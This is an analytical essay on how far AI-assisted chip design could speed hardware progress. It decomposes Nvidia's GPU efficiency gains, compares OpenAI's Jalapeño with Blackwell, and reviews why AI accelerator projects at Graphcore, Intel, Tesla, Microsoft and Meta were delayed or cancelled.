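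The foundry also needs machines, and the wait for them can be as long as the time saved. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt High-NA EUV, a newer type of EUV machine that prints finer features, until 2030. Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production by then, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

Reliability tests, which can take six weeks, add less time as long as the chips pass. But if a test shows that a new material wears out too quickly, the foundry has to change the recipe, make new wafers and repeat the test, which adds about 23 weeks at the ordinary pace.

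Some of the work around a new node is ordinary design labor, which AI can speed up more directly. Suppliers of design software and licensed circuit blocks need several months to prepare their products for a node, according to Wong and colleagues. Apple, Nvidia and AMD also have teams that work with TSMC to customize its standard cells. This can improve power, performance and area by as much as 15 percent, which is similar to the speed gain from a whole new node. AI agents could make this customization affordable for smaller companies, if TSMC gave those companies the same access.

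Foundries' recent public figures don't show how much development time AI has saved. In the most encouraging report, Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said in August 2026 that defects in the company's 14A process were falling faster than in any Intel process since 22 nanometers. Tom's Hardware cautions that Intel may now define a defect differently. Intel developed the 22-nanometer process around 2010, long before today's AI models, so defects can fall this fast without them.

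## How much hardware improvement comes from better design

A full process node now lets a chip do about 1.4 times as much work with the same energy, and a new one arrives roughly every three years. AI chips have improved much faster. At peak, Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU from 2024, does about 5,000 times as many operations per second as its K20X from 2012. Smaller transistors can't explain most of this gain. Automated design might still not speed up progress by a similar amount, because some of the gain came from bigger dies and higher power, and some of it exists only on specification sheets.

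### Splitting a gain into factors

A chip's speed is the product of four things:

operations per second = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × clock speed × share of the time the units are busy

A newer process node fits more arithmetic units on the die and lets them run faster. A larger die or a package that joins several dies also adds units. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller units, so more fit in the same area. A better architecture gets more operations out of each unit or wastes less energy in the surrounding circuitry, and faster memory reduces the time units spend waiting for data. Power limits total throughput, because a chip that gets too hot has to slow down or switch units off.

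These factors multiply, so logarithms give each one's share of the total:

share = ln(factor) / ln(total gain)

If a shorter number format makes a chip 8 times as fast and a larger die makes it 2 times as fast, the total gain is 16 times, or four doublings. The format accounts for three of the four doublings, or 75 percent.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down a gain of this kind in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). He compared the K20X chip, which can do 3.94 trillion operations a second, with the H100, which can do 4,000 trillion. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) he added the B200, at 20,000 trillion.

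| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | Share | K20X to B200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Process node | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Two dies instead of one | – | – | 2× | 8% |
| Total | 1,000× | 100% | 4,800× | 100% |

Nvidia designed the K20X for graphics and scientific computing, so it did its arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Neural networks tolerate much more rounding, and the H100 can run them with 8-bit numbers. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so a multiplier's energy use grows with the square of the number of bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 should therefore cut energy use 16-fold. Dally's figures for integer multiplication, 3.1 picojoules at 32 bits and 0.2 at 8, are close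 to that ratio.

The gain from complex instructions comes from doing more arithmetic per instruction. A GPU spends about 30 picojoules on fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs, however much arithmetic the instruction does. (All these energy figures are for an old 45-nanometer process.)

| Instruction | Operations | Energy for arithmetic | Energy for overhead | Total per operation |
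|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
| Four multiplications and additions | 8 | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
| Multiplying two 4×4 matrices | 128 | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 1.1 pJ |

The matrix instruction uses about one-fourteenth as much energy per operation as the simplest instruction. Nvidia introduced it in 2017 with the V100, which did 125 trillion operations a second, compared with 21 trillion for its predecessor, the P100. The later Quadro RTX 8000 reached 261 trillion. Dally counts all three chips as 16-nanometer, so almost none of the twelvefold gain from the P100 to the RTX 8000 came from process technology. This is the clearest evidence in his data that better design can matter more than better transistors.

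Nvidia's GPUs since the A100 can use sparsity to skip two of every four weights if those two are zero. A model benefits only if its developers have prepared it to fit that pattern.

### What the peak figures leave out

The B200's performance per watt is 1,250 times the K20X's, according to Dally, so it must use about four times as much power. The second die accounts for a factor of two of that increase. The other factors in the table multiply to 2,400, almost twice the gain in performance per watt. About a factor of two listed in the table under design or process therefore seems to have come from running each die at higher power.

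Peak speed also rises faster than the speed customers get. On Dally's chart, the A100 does ten times as many operations per second as the V100, but that figure counts 8-bit arithmetic with zeros skipped. *Defying Moore* trained six standard AI models on both chips and found that the A100 was only 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast.

How much faster the B200 is than the H100 depends on the measure. Peak speed rose fivefold. Using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones doubled it and the second die doubled it again, which leaves a factor of 1.25 for everything else. Memory bandwidth rose 2.4-fold, from 3.4 to 8 terabytes a second. Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can write text for one user, so that task would be about 2.4 times as fast with the same number format.

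Software accounts for some of the measured gains too. In MLPerf's training tests, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 was in its first results, but better software alone had since made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster.

Like its predecessor Blackwell, Nvidia's 2026 Rubin GPU has two large dies and 4-bit arithmetic, so neither can explain its improvement over Blackwell. Shan and colleagues put Vera Rubin's performance per megawatt at 5.4 times that of the GB200. Moving from 4 to 3 nanometers accounts for at most a factor of about 1.4, or a fifth of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from newer memory, architecture, networking and software, but the published figures don't separate their contributions.

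Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, for a fixed number format, performance per dollar has grown about 30 percent a year over the longer term, and the performance per watt of leading chips about 40 percent a year. Growth of 40 percent a year compounds to a 57-fold gain over 12 years, compared with Dally's 1,250-fold. Shorter formats probably account for most of the 22-fold difference.

### Why shorter numbers run out

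Since the K20X, Nvidia has cut the numbers its GPUs compute with from 32 bits to 4, which is three halvings. Only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1. A 4-bit number can take 16 values and a 2-bit number only four, so each halving makes it harder to keep a model accurate.

Storing numbers in four bits already takes some ingenuity. In a talk published in June 2026 in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally explained that Nvidia gives up precision on rare extreme values so that the 16 available values can cover the common ones. It also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers. This raises the true length to 4.5 bits per number, but makes four bits almost as accurate as six normally are.

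The energy saved by using shorter numbers in arithmetic is also limited. In an experimental Nvidia accelerator, arithmetic used 47 percent of the energy and moving data used most of the rest. If the arithmetic used no energy, the chip would be only 1/(1 − 0.47) = 1.9 times as efficient. Shorter numbers also reduce the energy used to move data, but only in proportion to their length, not its square.

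Chip designers can still get more speed from 4-bit arithmetic, though. The B200 is twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Jalapeño is 3.9 times as fast, according to the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which are 3.4 quadrillion operations a second at 8 bits and 13.4 quadrillion at 4.

Designers could also change how bits represent numbers. If a chip stores numbers as logarithms, it can multiply them by adding. At 4 bits, the largest rounding error is 9 percent for logarithmic numbers, 13 percent for ordinary floating-point numbers and 33 percent for integers. Addition becomes harder, but a chip can put off the difficult part until it has summed thousands of products.

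Reducing data movement may offer more. Reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes about 640 picojoules, while reading it from a small memory beside the arithmetic units takes 5. In 2024 Dally expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement combined to make hardware another 10 times more efficient. He expected a further gain of 10 to 100 times from more efficient AI models.

These ideas take years to reach products. Dally published a paper on sparse networks in 2015 and then spent four or five years working out how to make sparsity practical in hardware. His group's 2021 paper on scaling factors led to the 4-bit format in Blackwell. Much of this research consists of testing ideas in simulation, which AI agents could probably speed up.

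Dally's research team at NVIDIA has more than 300 people, according to the company's *Heeding Huang's Law*, and he estimates that designing one new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. AI could save far more labor in GPU design than in research, but the largest gains in Dally's table depended on a few good ideas.

### The accelerator wall

By contrast, Fuchs and Wentzlaff found in a well-known study, *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), that most of the improvement in specialized chips came from better transistors. They warned that gains would therefore slow sharply once transistors stopped improving.

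Their measure, the chip specialization return, is

specialization return = total gain / gain expected from the chip's physical properties

The expected gain is estimated with a model of how a chip's potential speed depends on its process node, die size, clock speed and power, built from data sheets for 2,613 CPUs and GPUs. A return of 1 means a chip improved only as much as its transistors allowed.

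| Chips | Total gain in speed | Specialization return |
|---|---|---|
| Custom Bitcoin miners, per unit of area | 510× | 1.7× |
| Video decoders | 64× | Below 1 for the fastest chips |
| GPUs running games | Up to 16× | 1.0–1.6× |
| FPGAs running AlexNet, an image-recognition network | 24× | Up to 6× |

For the Bitcoin miners, transistors account for a factor of 307, which is 92 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Dally's figure for the transistors' share of the gain in Nvidia's GPUs is 13 percent.

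Part of the difference comes from the work the chips do. A Bitcoin miner has to compute a fixed function exactly, so its designers can't use shorter numbers or skip part of the calculation. A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, calls such tasks confined, because designers run out of improvements soon after the first reasonable chip. AI researchers, however, keep changing their models and can adapt them to the hardware. Neural networks also had the best specialization return in the study, although that return stopped improving among the fastest chips.

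The starting points also differ. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's 510-fold gain starts from chips already specialized for mining. Those early chips were about a thousand times better than an ordinary CPU, which was a one-time gain. Dally starts with a GPU that Nvidia hadn't designed for AI, so his total includes most of the one-time gain from specializing it.

The largest difference is in what each method credits to transistors. Dally credits the process node only with better performance per watt. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also credit transistors with the extra speed that a chip gets from having more of them. The K20X has about 7 billion transistors and runs at 0.73 GHz, while the H100 has 80 billion and runs at about 1.8 GHz. In a rough version of their method,

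physical gain = (80 / 7.1) × (1.8 / 0.73) = about 28

Transistors account for a factor of 28, which is 48 percent of a thousandfold gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 36 is still far more than the researchers found for any other kind of chip. Their full model also allows for power limits, so under it transistors would probably account for less of the gain.

Both results are useful because they describe different alternatives. Nvidia might have gained up to 28-fold instead of 1,000-fold if it had put more copies of the K20X's circuits on a chip with each new node without improving the design. If it had improved the design but stayed at 28 nanometers, it couldn't have fitted nearly as many arithmetic units on a die. Dally's 13 percent therefore understates how much the design gains depended on new factories.

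Fuchs and Wentzlaff also forecast that neural networks on FPGAs would become only 2.1 to 3.4 times faster by the time chips reached 5 nanometers, which they took to be the last node. The H100, from the 5-nanometer generation, has 32 times the V100's peak speed. Peak speed on a GPU isn't directly comparable to measured speed on an FPGA, but the forecast allowed too little for new number formats and larger power budgets. *Defying Moore* is more optimistic about design. It models a specialized 12-nanometer chip called Galileo and finds that it could outperform both the 7-nanometer A100 and the H100 on AI work, though nobody has built it.

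### What AI has improved so far

The published gains from AI design are much smaller than Dally's factors, and most apply to individual circuits. OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published on November 18, 2026, covers Jalapeño, work with AMD, and RISC-V cores, which are processors that use an open instruction set. The cell area of Jalapeño's matrix engine fell by 10 percent. Cell area includes the logic gates but not the gaps between them, so the finished block may shrink by a different amount.

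OpenAI's models improved PPA (power, performance and area) by up to 14 percent on circuits for an upcoming AMD GPU. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, makes this sound like an improvement to the whole GPU. The 14 percent could mean a smaller circuit, a faster one, one that uses less power, or some mixture.

Suppose the improved circuits use 14 percent less power at the same speed. If they account for 30 percent of the chip's power, and the chips account for 70 percent of the system's, the savings are:

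| What the company measures | Reduction in power |
|---|---|
| The circuits | 14% |
| The chip | 0.30 × 14% = 4.2% |
| The system | 0.70 × 4.2% = 2.9% |

A data center with a fixed power supply could then run about 3 percent more of these systems. At Epoch AI's rate of 40 percent a year, that equals about one month of progress in performance per watt. A 14 percent power saving across the whole system would equal about five months.

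AI agents could come closer to the larger figure by working through every block on the chip, which few companies have enough engineers to do. A 14 percent gain in speed across all of a chip's logic would match what TSMC promises from a full node. But the agents would have to find further improvements to repeat the gain on the same circuits, and optimizing the logic doesn't improve the memory.

Ferreira also reports a claim that the project did a year's worth of chip development in less than five months. Saving development time is a separate benefit from a better circuit, and it gets the chip finished sooner only if the work was on the critical path.

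The models optimized existing RISC-V cores and designed a new one from a specification. Designing a whole core is a broader test than shrinking one circuit, but these cores are much simpler than AI accelerators.

### Jalapeño against Blackwell

Jalapeño's benchmark gains are for a whole system, and they are far larger than 14 percent. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that Jalapeño had 1.5 to 1.9 times the peak throughput per kilowatt of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. SemiAnalysis attributes the chip's success to "extreme hardware software codesign" and notes that first-generation chips usually aren't competitive.

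The specifications explain much of the result. The table compares Jalapeño with one GPU in Nvidia's GB300 system.

| Measure | Jalapeño | GB300 | Jalapeño's advantage per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power | 700 W | 1,400 W | – |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second, without sparsity | 13.4 quadrillion | 15 quadrillion | 1.8× |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 3.9× |
| Highest throughput on DeepSeek R1 | 13,700 tokens/s | 16,500 tokens/s | 1.7× |

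Jalapeño's 1.7-fold advantage in throughput is close to its 1.8-fold advantage in peak arithmetic, which is usually what limits throughput when a chip serves many users at once. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño performed 2.1 to 4.1 times better on highly interactive work, where memory bandwidth matters more.

Only part of Jalapeño's 1.7-fold gain per watt over Blackwell comes from design. Jalapeño's compute die uses a 3-nanometer process and Blackwell uses a 4-nanometer one, which could account for a factor of up to about 1.4 per watt. If the process accounts for all of that, a factor of about 1.2 is left for the architecture, memory and software combined. Jalapeño also uses HBM4, a newer generation of memory than Blackwell's, which helps explain its bandwidth.

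OpenAI's designers still had to make good use of that bandwidth. They divided the chip into 64 slices, each with its own section of memory, so that data travels shorter distances and arrives at predictable times. They could also design for a narrower job, because Jalapeño isn't meant for training new models. Axios notes that OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for that.

In the same tests, at the fastest response speed the GB300 reached on DeepSeek R1, 169 tokens a second for each user, Jalapeño delivered 104 times as much throughput per kilowatt. The GB300 can serve very few users at once at that speed, so its throughput falls to 1 percent of its maximum, while Jalapeño's falls only to 62 percent. The 104-fold figure matters to a company selling very fast responses, but it greatly overstates how much computing power Jalapeño adds overall.

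Comparing the chips by rated power also leaves some uncertainty. Jalapeño's sustained power draw never exceeded 550 watts on the tested workloads, so using measured power would raise its throughput per watt by at least 27 percent. Nvidia's chips may also have drawn less than their rated power, but OpenAI published no equivalent measurement for them.

AI's measured contribution to the circuits explains little of Jalapeño's lead. Even if the smaller matrix engine freed 3 percent of the die, as in the earlier example, and throughput rose by the same 3 percent, that would account for only about 6 percent of the 1.7-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. AI may have contributed more by helping engineers compare possible implementations and write faster software, but OpenAI hasn't published a test that separates those effects from the work of its engineers.

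## Why past AI accelerator projects were delayed or dropped

Since 2016, startups, chip companies and large buyers have started dozens of AI accelerator projects and delayed or dropped many of them, sometimes after the chips worked. Faster design would have saved only some of these projects. In the best-documented cases, the problem was more often weak software, too few customers or a change in AI models than a flaw in the chip. Microsoft's Braga is the clearest exception.

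### Startups with working chips

| Company | What it offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Graphcore | A processor that holds AI models in memory on the chip itself | Revenue of $2.7 million in 2022. SoftBank bought the company in 2024 |
| Groq | A chip for running models very quickly | Few customers until 2024. Nvidia licensed its technology and hired its founder in December 2025, reportedly for $20 billion |
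| Wave Computing | A processor and servers for training neural networks | Bankruptcy in April 2020. It emerged in 2021 as MIPS, a processor business it had bought in 2018 |
| Mythic | Chips that calculate with analog currents in flash memory | Out of money in November 2022. It raised $13 million in 2023 and $125 million in 2025 |

Graphcore shipped several generations of chips, and in 2020 investors valued it at about $2.8 billion. But customers had to move their models to Graphcore's software, and few did. In 2022 the company sold almost nothing and lost about $205 million before tax, so its costs were around $207 million. If AI had halved all of those costs, Graphcore would still have lost about $100 million that year.

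Cheaper design would have helped Mythic more. It already had chips to sell when its money ran out, and a smaller payroll would have given it more time to find buyers. Its later fundraising suggests that investors still saw promise in the technology.

### Intel's three attempts and Tesla's Dojo

Intel bought the startup Nervana in 2016 and said in October 2017 that it would ship the first Nervana chip by the end of the year. Only a few partners received it, and Intel delayed the commercial version until 2019. In December 2019, Intel paid $2 billion for Habana Labs, which made competing accelerators, and within weeks it stopped developing Nervana's training chip. A faster design team might have given Nervana two years to win customers before Intel looked for a replacement.

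Habana's Gaudi chips reached the market, but Intel missed its target of selling $500 million of them in 2024. Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive, blamed software that wasn't easy enough to use and the switch from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3. The second reason suggests that releasing chips more often may not win customers, since each new chip can mean more software work for the buyer.

The third attempt, Falcon Shores, was due in 2024 and was meant to combine a CPU and a GPU in one package. Intel postponed it to 2025, then dropped the CPU, and in January 2025 decided to use the chip only for internal testing. Citing industry feedback, Intel said it would focus on a successor, Jaguar Shores, sold as part of a complete rack system. Faster design would have finished Falcon Shores sooner, but Intel came to think customers didn't want it.

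Tesla presented Dojo, a supercomputer built from its own training chips, in August 2021. Tesla began production in 2023 while still buying large numbers of Nvidia GPUs. In August 2025 Elon Musk broke up the Dojo team, after about 20 of its members had reportedly left for a startup. He said it made no sense to split Tesla's engineers between two quite different chip designs, Dojo's and the one for its cars. A shortage of design engineers was part of his stated reason, so AI agents might have changed the decision. In January 2026, with the next car chip's design in good shape, Musk said Tesla would restart work on Dojo 3.

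### Microsoft's Braga

Microsoft announced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023 and described it as built to run AI in the cloud. But The Decoder's *Microsoft’s Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia’s Blackwell* reports that Microsoft developed the chip in 2019 for image processing and was still only testing it internally by mid-2025. TechSpot also attributes the chip's limited use to a design that predates the surge in language models. Microsoft dropped a separate chip for training in early 2024.

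Microsoft's next AI chip, code-named Braga, was due in data centers in 2025. That June, Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025) relayed a report that mass production had slipped by at least six months. OpenAI, a major user of Microsoft's data centers, had asked for new features late in development. The changes made the chip unstable in simulations, but managers kept the original date for freezing the design. Some teams lost up to 20 percent of their members under the pressure, according to TechSpot.

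AI could help most with this kind of delay. Each late feature meant changing the RTL and repeating some of the verification, with fewer and fewer people to do the work. Agents could have done much of it, but people would still have had to decide whether OpenAI's features were worth the delay.

The stages after tapeout seem to have gone quickly. Microsoft launched Braga as Maia 200 in January 2026, with chips already installed in an Iowa data center. Microsoft's *Maia 200* reports that AI models were running within days of the first packaged chips arriving, and that the time from first silicon to first rack was less than half that of unnamed comparable programs. It attributes this speed to detailed simulation of the whole system and early tests of the network and liquid cooling. Even a rushed chip needs about six months for masks, wafers and packaging, so Braga must have taped out by about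 mid-2025, roughly when the delay became public.

The people who leaked the delay expected Braga, now called Maia 200, to fall well short of Nvidia's Blackwell. They were right about peak speed per chip. Maia 200 does about 10 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, two-thirds of the 15 quadrillion for Nvidia's GB300. But Maia 200 is rated at 750 watts and the GB300 at 1,400, which puts Maia 200 about 26 percent ahead per watt. The Decoder had reported that Microsoft wasn't expected to compete on performance per watt until Maia 300. Specifications can overstate a chip's real performance, and Microsoft itself makes a more modest claim, that Maia 200 delivers 30 percent better performance per dollar than the newest hardware it already had.

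Peddie (2026), in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*, reports that Maia 200 was running Microsoft's Copilot assistant by October 2026. Braga's delay did not push back Maia 300, which is still due to enter production deployment in 2027. Microsoft hasn't said how much of its AI work runs on the chips. Milwaukee Sun's *Microsoft eyes September launch for Maia 300 AI chip* says Microsoft has trailed Alphabet and Amazon in scaling up its own chips.

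### Meta's dropped chips

Meta started designing its first accelerator in 2020 for recommendation models, which choose the posts and ads that people see. The chip's specifications were 102 trillion 8-bit operations a second at 25 watts, which TechInsights' *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders* describes as competitive for its time. Meta planned a full rollout in 2022 and then cancelled it.

A Reuters investigation published by Cyprus Mail (2023) gives the most detailed explanation. Two people told Reuters that by 2021 Meta's combination of ordinary CPUs and its own chip was slower and less efficient than GPUs, which could also run more kinds of models. Meta then ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs. To use them, its data centers needed liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times as much networking capacity. Meta would have had to do that work even if it could design chips faster.

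Its later projects have had mixed results.

| Chip | Plan | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | Mass production by the end of 2025 | Production due to start in September 2026 |
| Arke (MTIA 450) | Mass deployment in early 2027 | First 12 chips arrived on September 1, 2026. Deployment due in the first half of 2027 |
| Astrid (MTIA 500) | Mass deployment in 2027 | Design due to finish around October 2026, with chips in data centers by the end of 2027 |
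| Olympus | Training and inference, in 2028 or 2029 | Cancelled |
| Phoebe | A chip using technology from Rivos, a startup Meta bought | Tapeout scheduled for 2028 |

Iris is about nine months late, if press reports of its original and new dates are both right. The original date comes from Wccftech, a weak source relaying a DIGITIMES report, and the new one from Pakistan Today (2026). Iris must be the chip Meta calls MTIA 400, the only one of the four chips Meta announced in March that was neither already in production nor known by another code name. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) says engineers had finished testing the MTIA 400 in the lab by March, so at least the last six months of the wait came after the design worked. Meta declined to comment on the timing.

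#### Three explanations for Olympus

The Information reported in February 2026 that Meta had dropped its Olympus AI training chip because of design problems, according to Çıtak (2026) in *Meta scraps advanced AI training chip after design roadblocks*. Five months later, *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026) blamed the cancellation on an overambitious system and package, and on software that was far from ready.

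Yee Jiun Song, the vice president in charge of Meta's chips, said in September that paying about 30 percent more for a chip that can both train and run models would be completely unacceptable at a scale of several gigawatts (杨, in *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*). With a fixed budget, Meta would get only about 77 percent as many chips (1/1.3).

These accounts are fairly consistent, because a complicated package takes longer to design and costs more to make. AI agents could have helped with the software and some of the package engineering, but the 30 percent premium would have remained unless the agents found a cheaper design.

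Meta had enough money to hire engineers. It paid more than $2.5 billion for Rivos, partly to gain a team that could manage manufacturing and testing without a partner like Broadcom. Ma and colleagues estimate that Meta could have built such a team for perhaps $100 million a year. At that rate, the purchase price would have funded the team for 25 years. Meta later laid off about 30 percent of the Rivos engineers who joined.

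Ma and colleagues also say that Meta changes its plans so often that some suppliers now prioritize Amazon's and Google's designs. Cheap design could make this worse because companies would lose less by abandoning a chip project, while suppliers that had reserved capacity for the chip would still lose out.

#### Arke and Astrid

Meta's Arke chip is going better. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Meta's New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* that the first chips performed within 2 to 3 percent of Meta's simulations and immediately ran several companies' models. Song saw no obvious design flaws but expected months more of debugging and tuning while TSMC raised its output.

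Astrid is scheduled to reach data centers at the end of 2027, roughly 14 months after its design is finished in about October 2026. The gap is that long even though Astrid goes into the same chassis and racks as the two chips before it.

Meta has committed to deploying more than a gigawatt of its own chips over 12 months. It plans to add about 7 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, so its own chips might supply around a seventh of the increase. It has also signed large deals for chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google.

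### Projects that worked

Google began using its first TPU in 2015. Its engineers later reported that they had designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. OpenAI's Jalapeño, with AI doing some of the work, will have taken about 22 months from first RTL to deployment if it meets its schedule, but it is a far more complex chip. Google left out most of what makes an accelerator slow to build. The first TPU only ran models that Google had already trained, used an older 28-nanometer process, had no HBM and took its instructions from an ordinary server.

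Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, now its chip design unit, in 2015 and made its first Trainium chip available in 2022. Trainium reached large-scale use with the second generation. In October 2025, Amazon opened a group of data centers with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic.

Google and Amazon kept going after limited early versions and gave their software teams years to catch up. They also had a guaranteed buyer, since they could use the chips in their own services, but so did Microsoft and Meta, so that alone can't explain the different outcomes. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Meta has now signed a multibillion-dollar deal for Google's TPUs.

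Meta has cancelled chip projects, but it says it has deployed hundreds of thousands of chips from its first two generations, mainly to run recommendation models. It designed the chips for that work and still had plenty of it when they arrived.

### What stopped each project

Most of the projects were delayed or dropped for several reasons, so they appear more than once in the table. The last column is a judgment about AI agents like today's, had they existed at the time.

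| Cause | Where it mattered | Would cheap, fast design labor have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Late or faulty design | Braga, Nervana, Olympus | Probably for Braga, by some months. Possibly for the others |
| Manufacturing | None of the dropped projects, as far as is known | No |
| Software | Gaudi 3, Graphcore, Olympus | Quite possibly, if the agents wrote software and not just RTL |
| Changed workload | Maia 100, Graphcore, Falcon Shores | Sometimes, by letting engineers fix the design later |
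| Lack of customers or money | Graphcore, Wave Computing, Mythic | It would have bought time, but not customers |
| Staff loss | Braga, Dojo | Partly. Agents can replace hours of work more easily than experienced leaders |
| Strategy | Nervana, Falcon Shores, Dojo, Olympus | Mostly no, although Tesla might have kept both designs |

Manufacturing problems rarely end AI accelerator projects. They tend to delay chips that companies badly want, as when Nvidia lost a few months on Blackwell. A company that has paid for masks and has customers waiting will usually pay for another attempt.

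The sample is skewed toward failures that became public. A startup's bankruptcy is public, but a large company can drop a chip without telling anyone. Reuters revealed Meta's 2022 cancellation only in April 2023, from an internal memo and interviews. The Decoder reported that Microsoft had abandoned a training chip more than a year after the decision. Other cancellations have probably never been reported, and chips dropped while still on paper are the least likely to come to light. Design problems may therefore be more common than the table suggests.

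There are also fewer independent accounts than there seem to be. Reuters, The Decoder and TechSpot all took the Braga story from one article in The Information, which relied on three people involved in the project. Wayne Ma, one of that article's two writers, is also the first author of the SemiAnalysis piece on Meta. Former employees may blame managers, managers may prefer to describe a failed design as a sensible way to save money, and suppliers have their own reasons to sound confident. Molla writes in *Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping training chip* that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, disputed what analysts were saying about Meta's chips after the reports about Olympus.

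### Chips overtaken by changes in models

Engineers have to guess what AI models will need when the chip arrives. Meta says chips often arrive two years later, by which time the workloads may have changed substantially.

The biggest recent change in AI workloads was from image recognition to large language models. ResNet-50, a standard image network when Graphcore and Groq started, has about 26 million weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 51 megabytes, which fits easily in on-chip memory. The language model Llama 2 70B has 70 billion weights and needs 140 gigabytes at the same precision.

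| Chip | Memory for weights | Chips needed to hold Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Groq's first chip | 0.23 GB, on the chip | About 610 |
| Graphcore's second generation | 0.9 GB, on the chip | About 160 |
| Nvidia's H100 | 80 GB of HBM | 2 |

Graphcore's systems could also keep weights in ordinary memory outside the chip, but fetching them from there was much slower.

Groq had the same problem in a worse form, but the change in models created a market for its chip. A language model answering one user needs fast memory most, and on-chip memory is extremely fast. With hundreds of chips working together, Groq could produce text faster than any GPU of the day, and developers noticed in 2024. If a quicker design team had replaced the chip in 2021 with something more like a GPU, Groq might have lost that advantage.

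Microsoft's Maia 100 used two of the company's own number formats, but the next chip dropped them for industry-standard ones, according to NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200*. Intel removed the CPU from Falcon Shores partly because it no longer wanted to fix the ratio of CPUs to GPUs while AI workloads were changing so fast.

Meta made a similar mistake with chips it bought. It ordered a version of Nvidia's GB200 rack with one GPU per CPU instead of two, because its recommendation models needed more CPU power and memory. Ma and colleagues calculate that these racks cost 14 percent more to own and run than the standard ones, and were worse for language models, which became Meta's priority. The change took little design work, since it amounted to leaving a GPU off each board, and the problem was that the recommendation teams' needs decided the order.

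#### How old the guess is

Design speed affects the age of the guess behind the newest chip a company can install. If a chip takes L months from design to production, and the company releases one every I months, the newest chip rests on a guess that is L months old on the day it arrives and L + I months old just before the next one. The average is

average age = L + I/2

Meta takes about two years to bring a chip from design to production and wants to release one roughly every six months, The Spokesman-Review reports. To do this, it works on several chips at once and replaces only some of the chiplets, the small dies that make up each accelerator. The table compares that plan with a slower one and with instant design, using Astrid's 14 months as the time that would remain if design were instant. The last column assumes, for illustration, a 20 percent chance each year that models change enough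 to make the chip a poor fit.

| Plan | L | I | Average age of the guess | Chance it still holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chip every two years | 24 | 24 | 36 months | 51% |
| A chip every six months | 24 | 6 | 27 months | 61% |
| Instant design, every two years | 14 | 24 | 26 months | 62% |
| Instant design, every six months | 14 | 6 | 17 months | 73% |

Releasing chips four times as often helps almost as much as making design instant, and cheap design labor can make both possible. But a company gains from frequent releases only if it keeps buying new chips, because the ones it installed two years ago are still running and were designed around an older guess about AI workloads.

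The date engineers stop changing the design matters more than the date they start. Microsoft tried to adapt Braga late, which delayed it by months. If AI makes late changes easier to check, as it may have done on Jalapeño, a company can wait longer to settle number formats, control logic and special instructions. The amount of HBM is harder to change late, because the package needs room for it and the company has to reserve the memory well in advance.

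A company can also make a chip less dependent on any one guess about how it will be used. Operators of Maia 300 will be able to assign more chips to reading prompts or to writing answers as demand changes, without new hardware. But Microsoft still had to choose the balance between memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed inside each chip. According to Peddie, Maia 300 has 2.5 times Maia 200's memory bandwidth and at most 36 percent more arithmetic speed, which suits models that write one token at a time. If the models of 2028 need much more arithmetic for every byte they read, the chip will have too little arithmetic speed for its memory bandwidth.

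## Whether cheaper design leads to more specialized chips

A company could avoid depending on one guess about AI workloads by making several chips, each suited to a different kind of model. But every design has its own NRE, the one-time cost that a company must recover from the chips it makes. AI agents could greatly reduce the labor part of that cost. The number of additional designs worth making would depend on labor's share of NRE and on whether the company could get wafers, memory and software for the new chips.

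### Published design costs

The most widely quoted estimates of chip design costs come from International Business Strategies (IBS), a consulting firm. IBS put the cost at about $40 million for a 28-nanometer chip, $217 million at 7 nanometers, $416 million at 5 and up to $590 million at 3, according to ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes*. It later estimated $725 million for a 2-nanometer chip, according to Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*.

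Sequoia's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* gives slightly higher figures of $450–500 million at 5 nanometers and $600–650 million at 3, and attributes 50 to 70 percent of the cost to labor. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, has invested in Ricursive, a startup that wants to automate chip design, so it has an interest in making design look expensive and labor-intensive.

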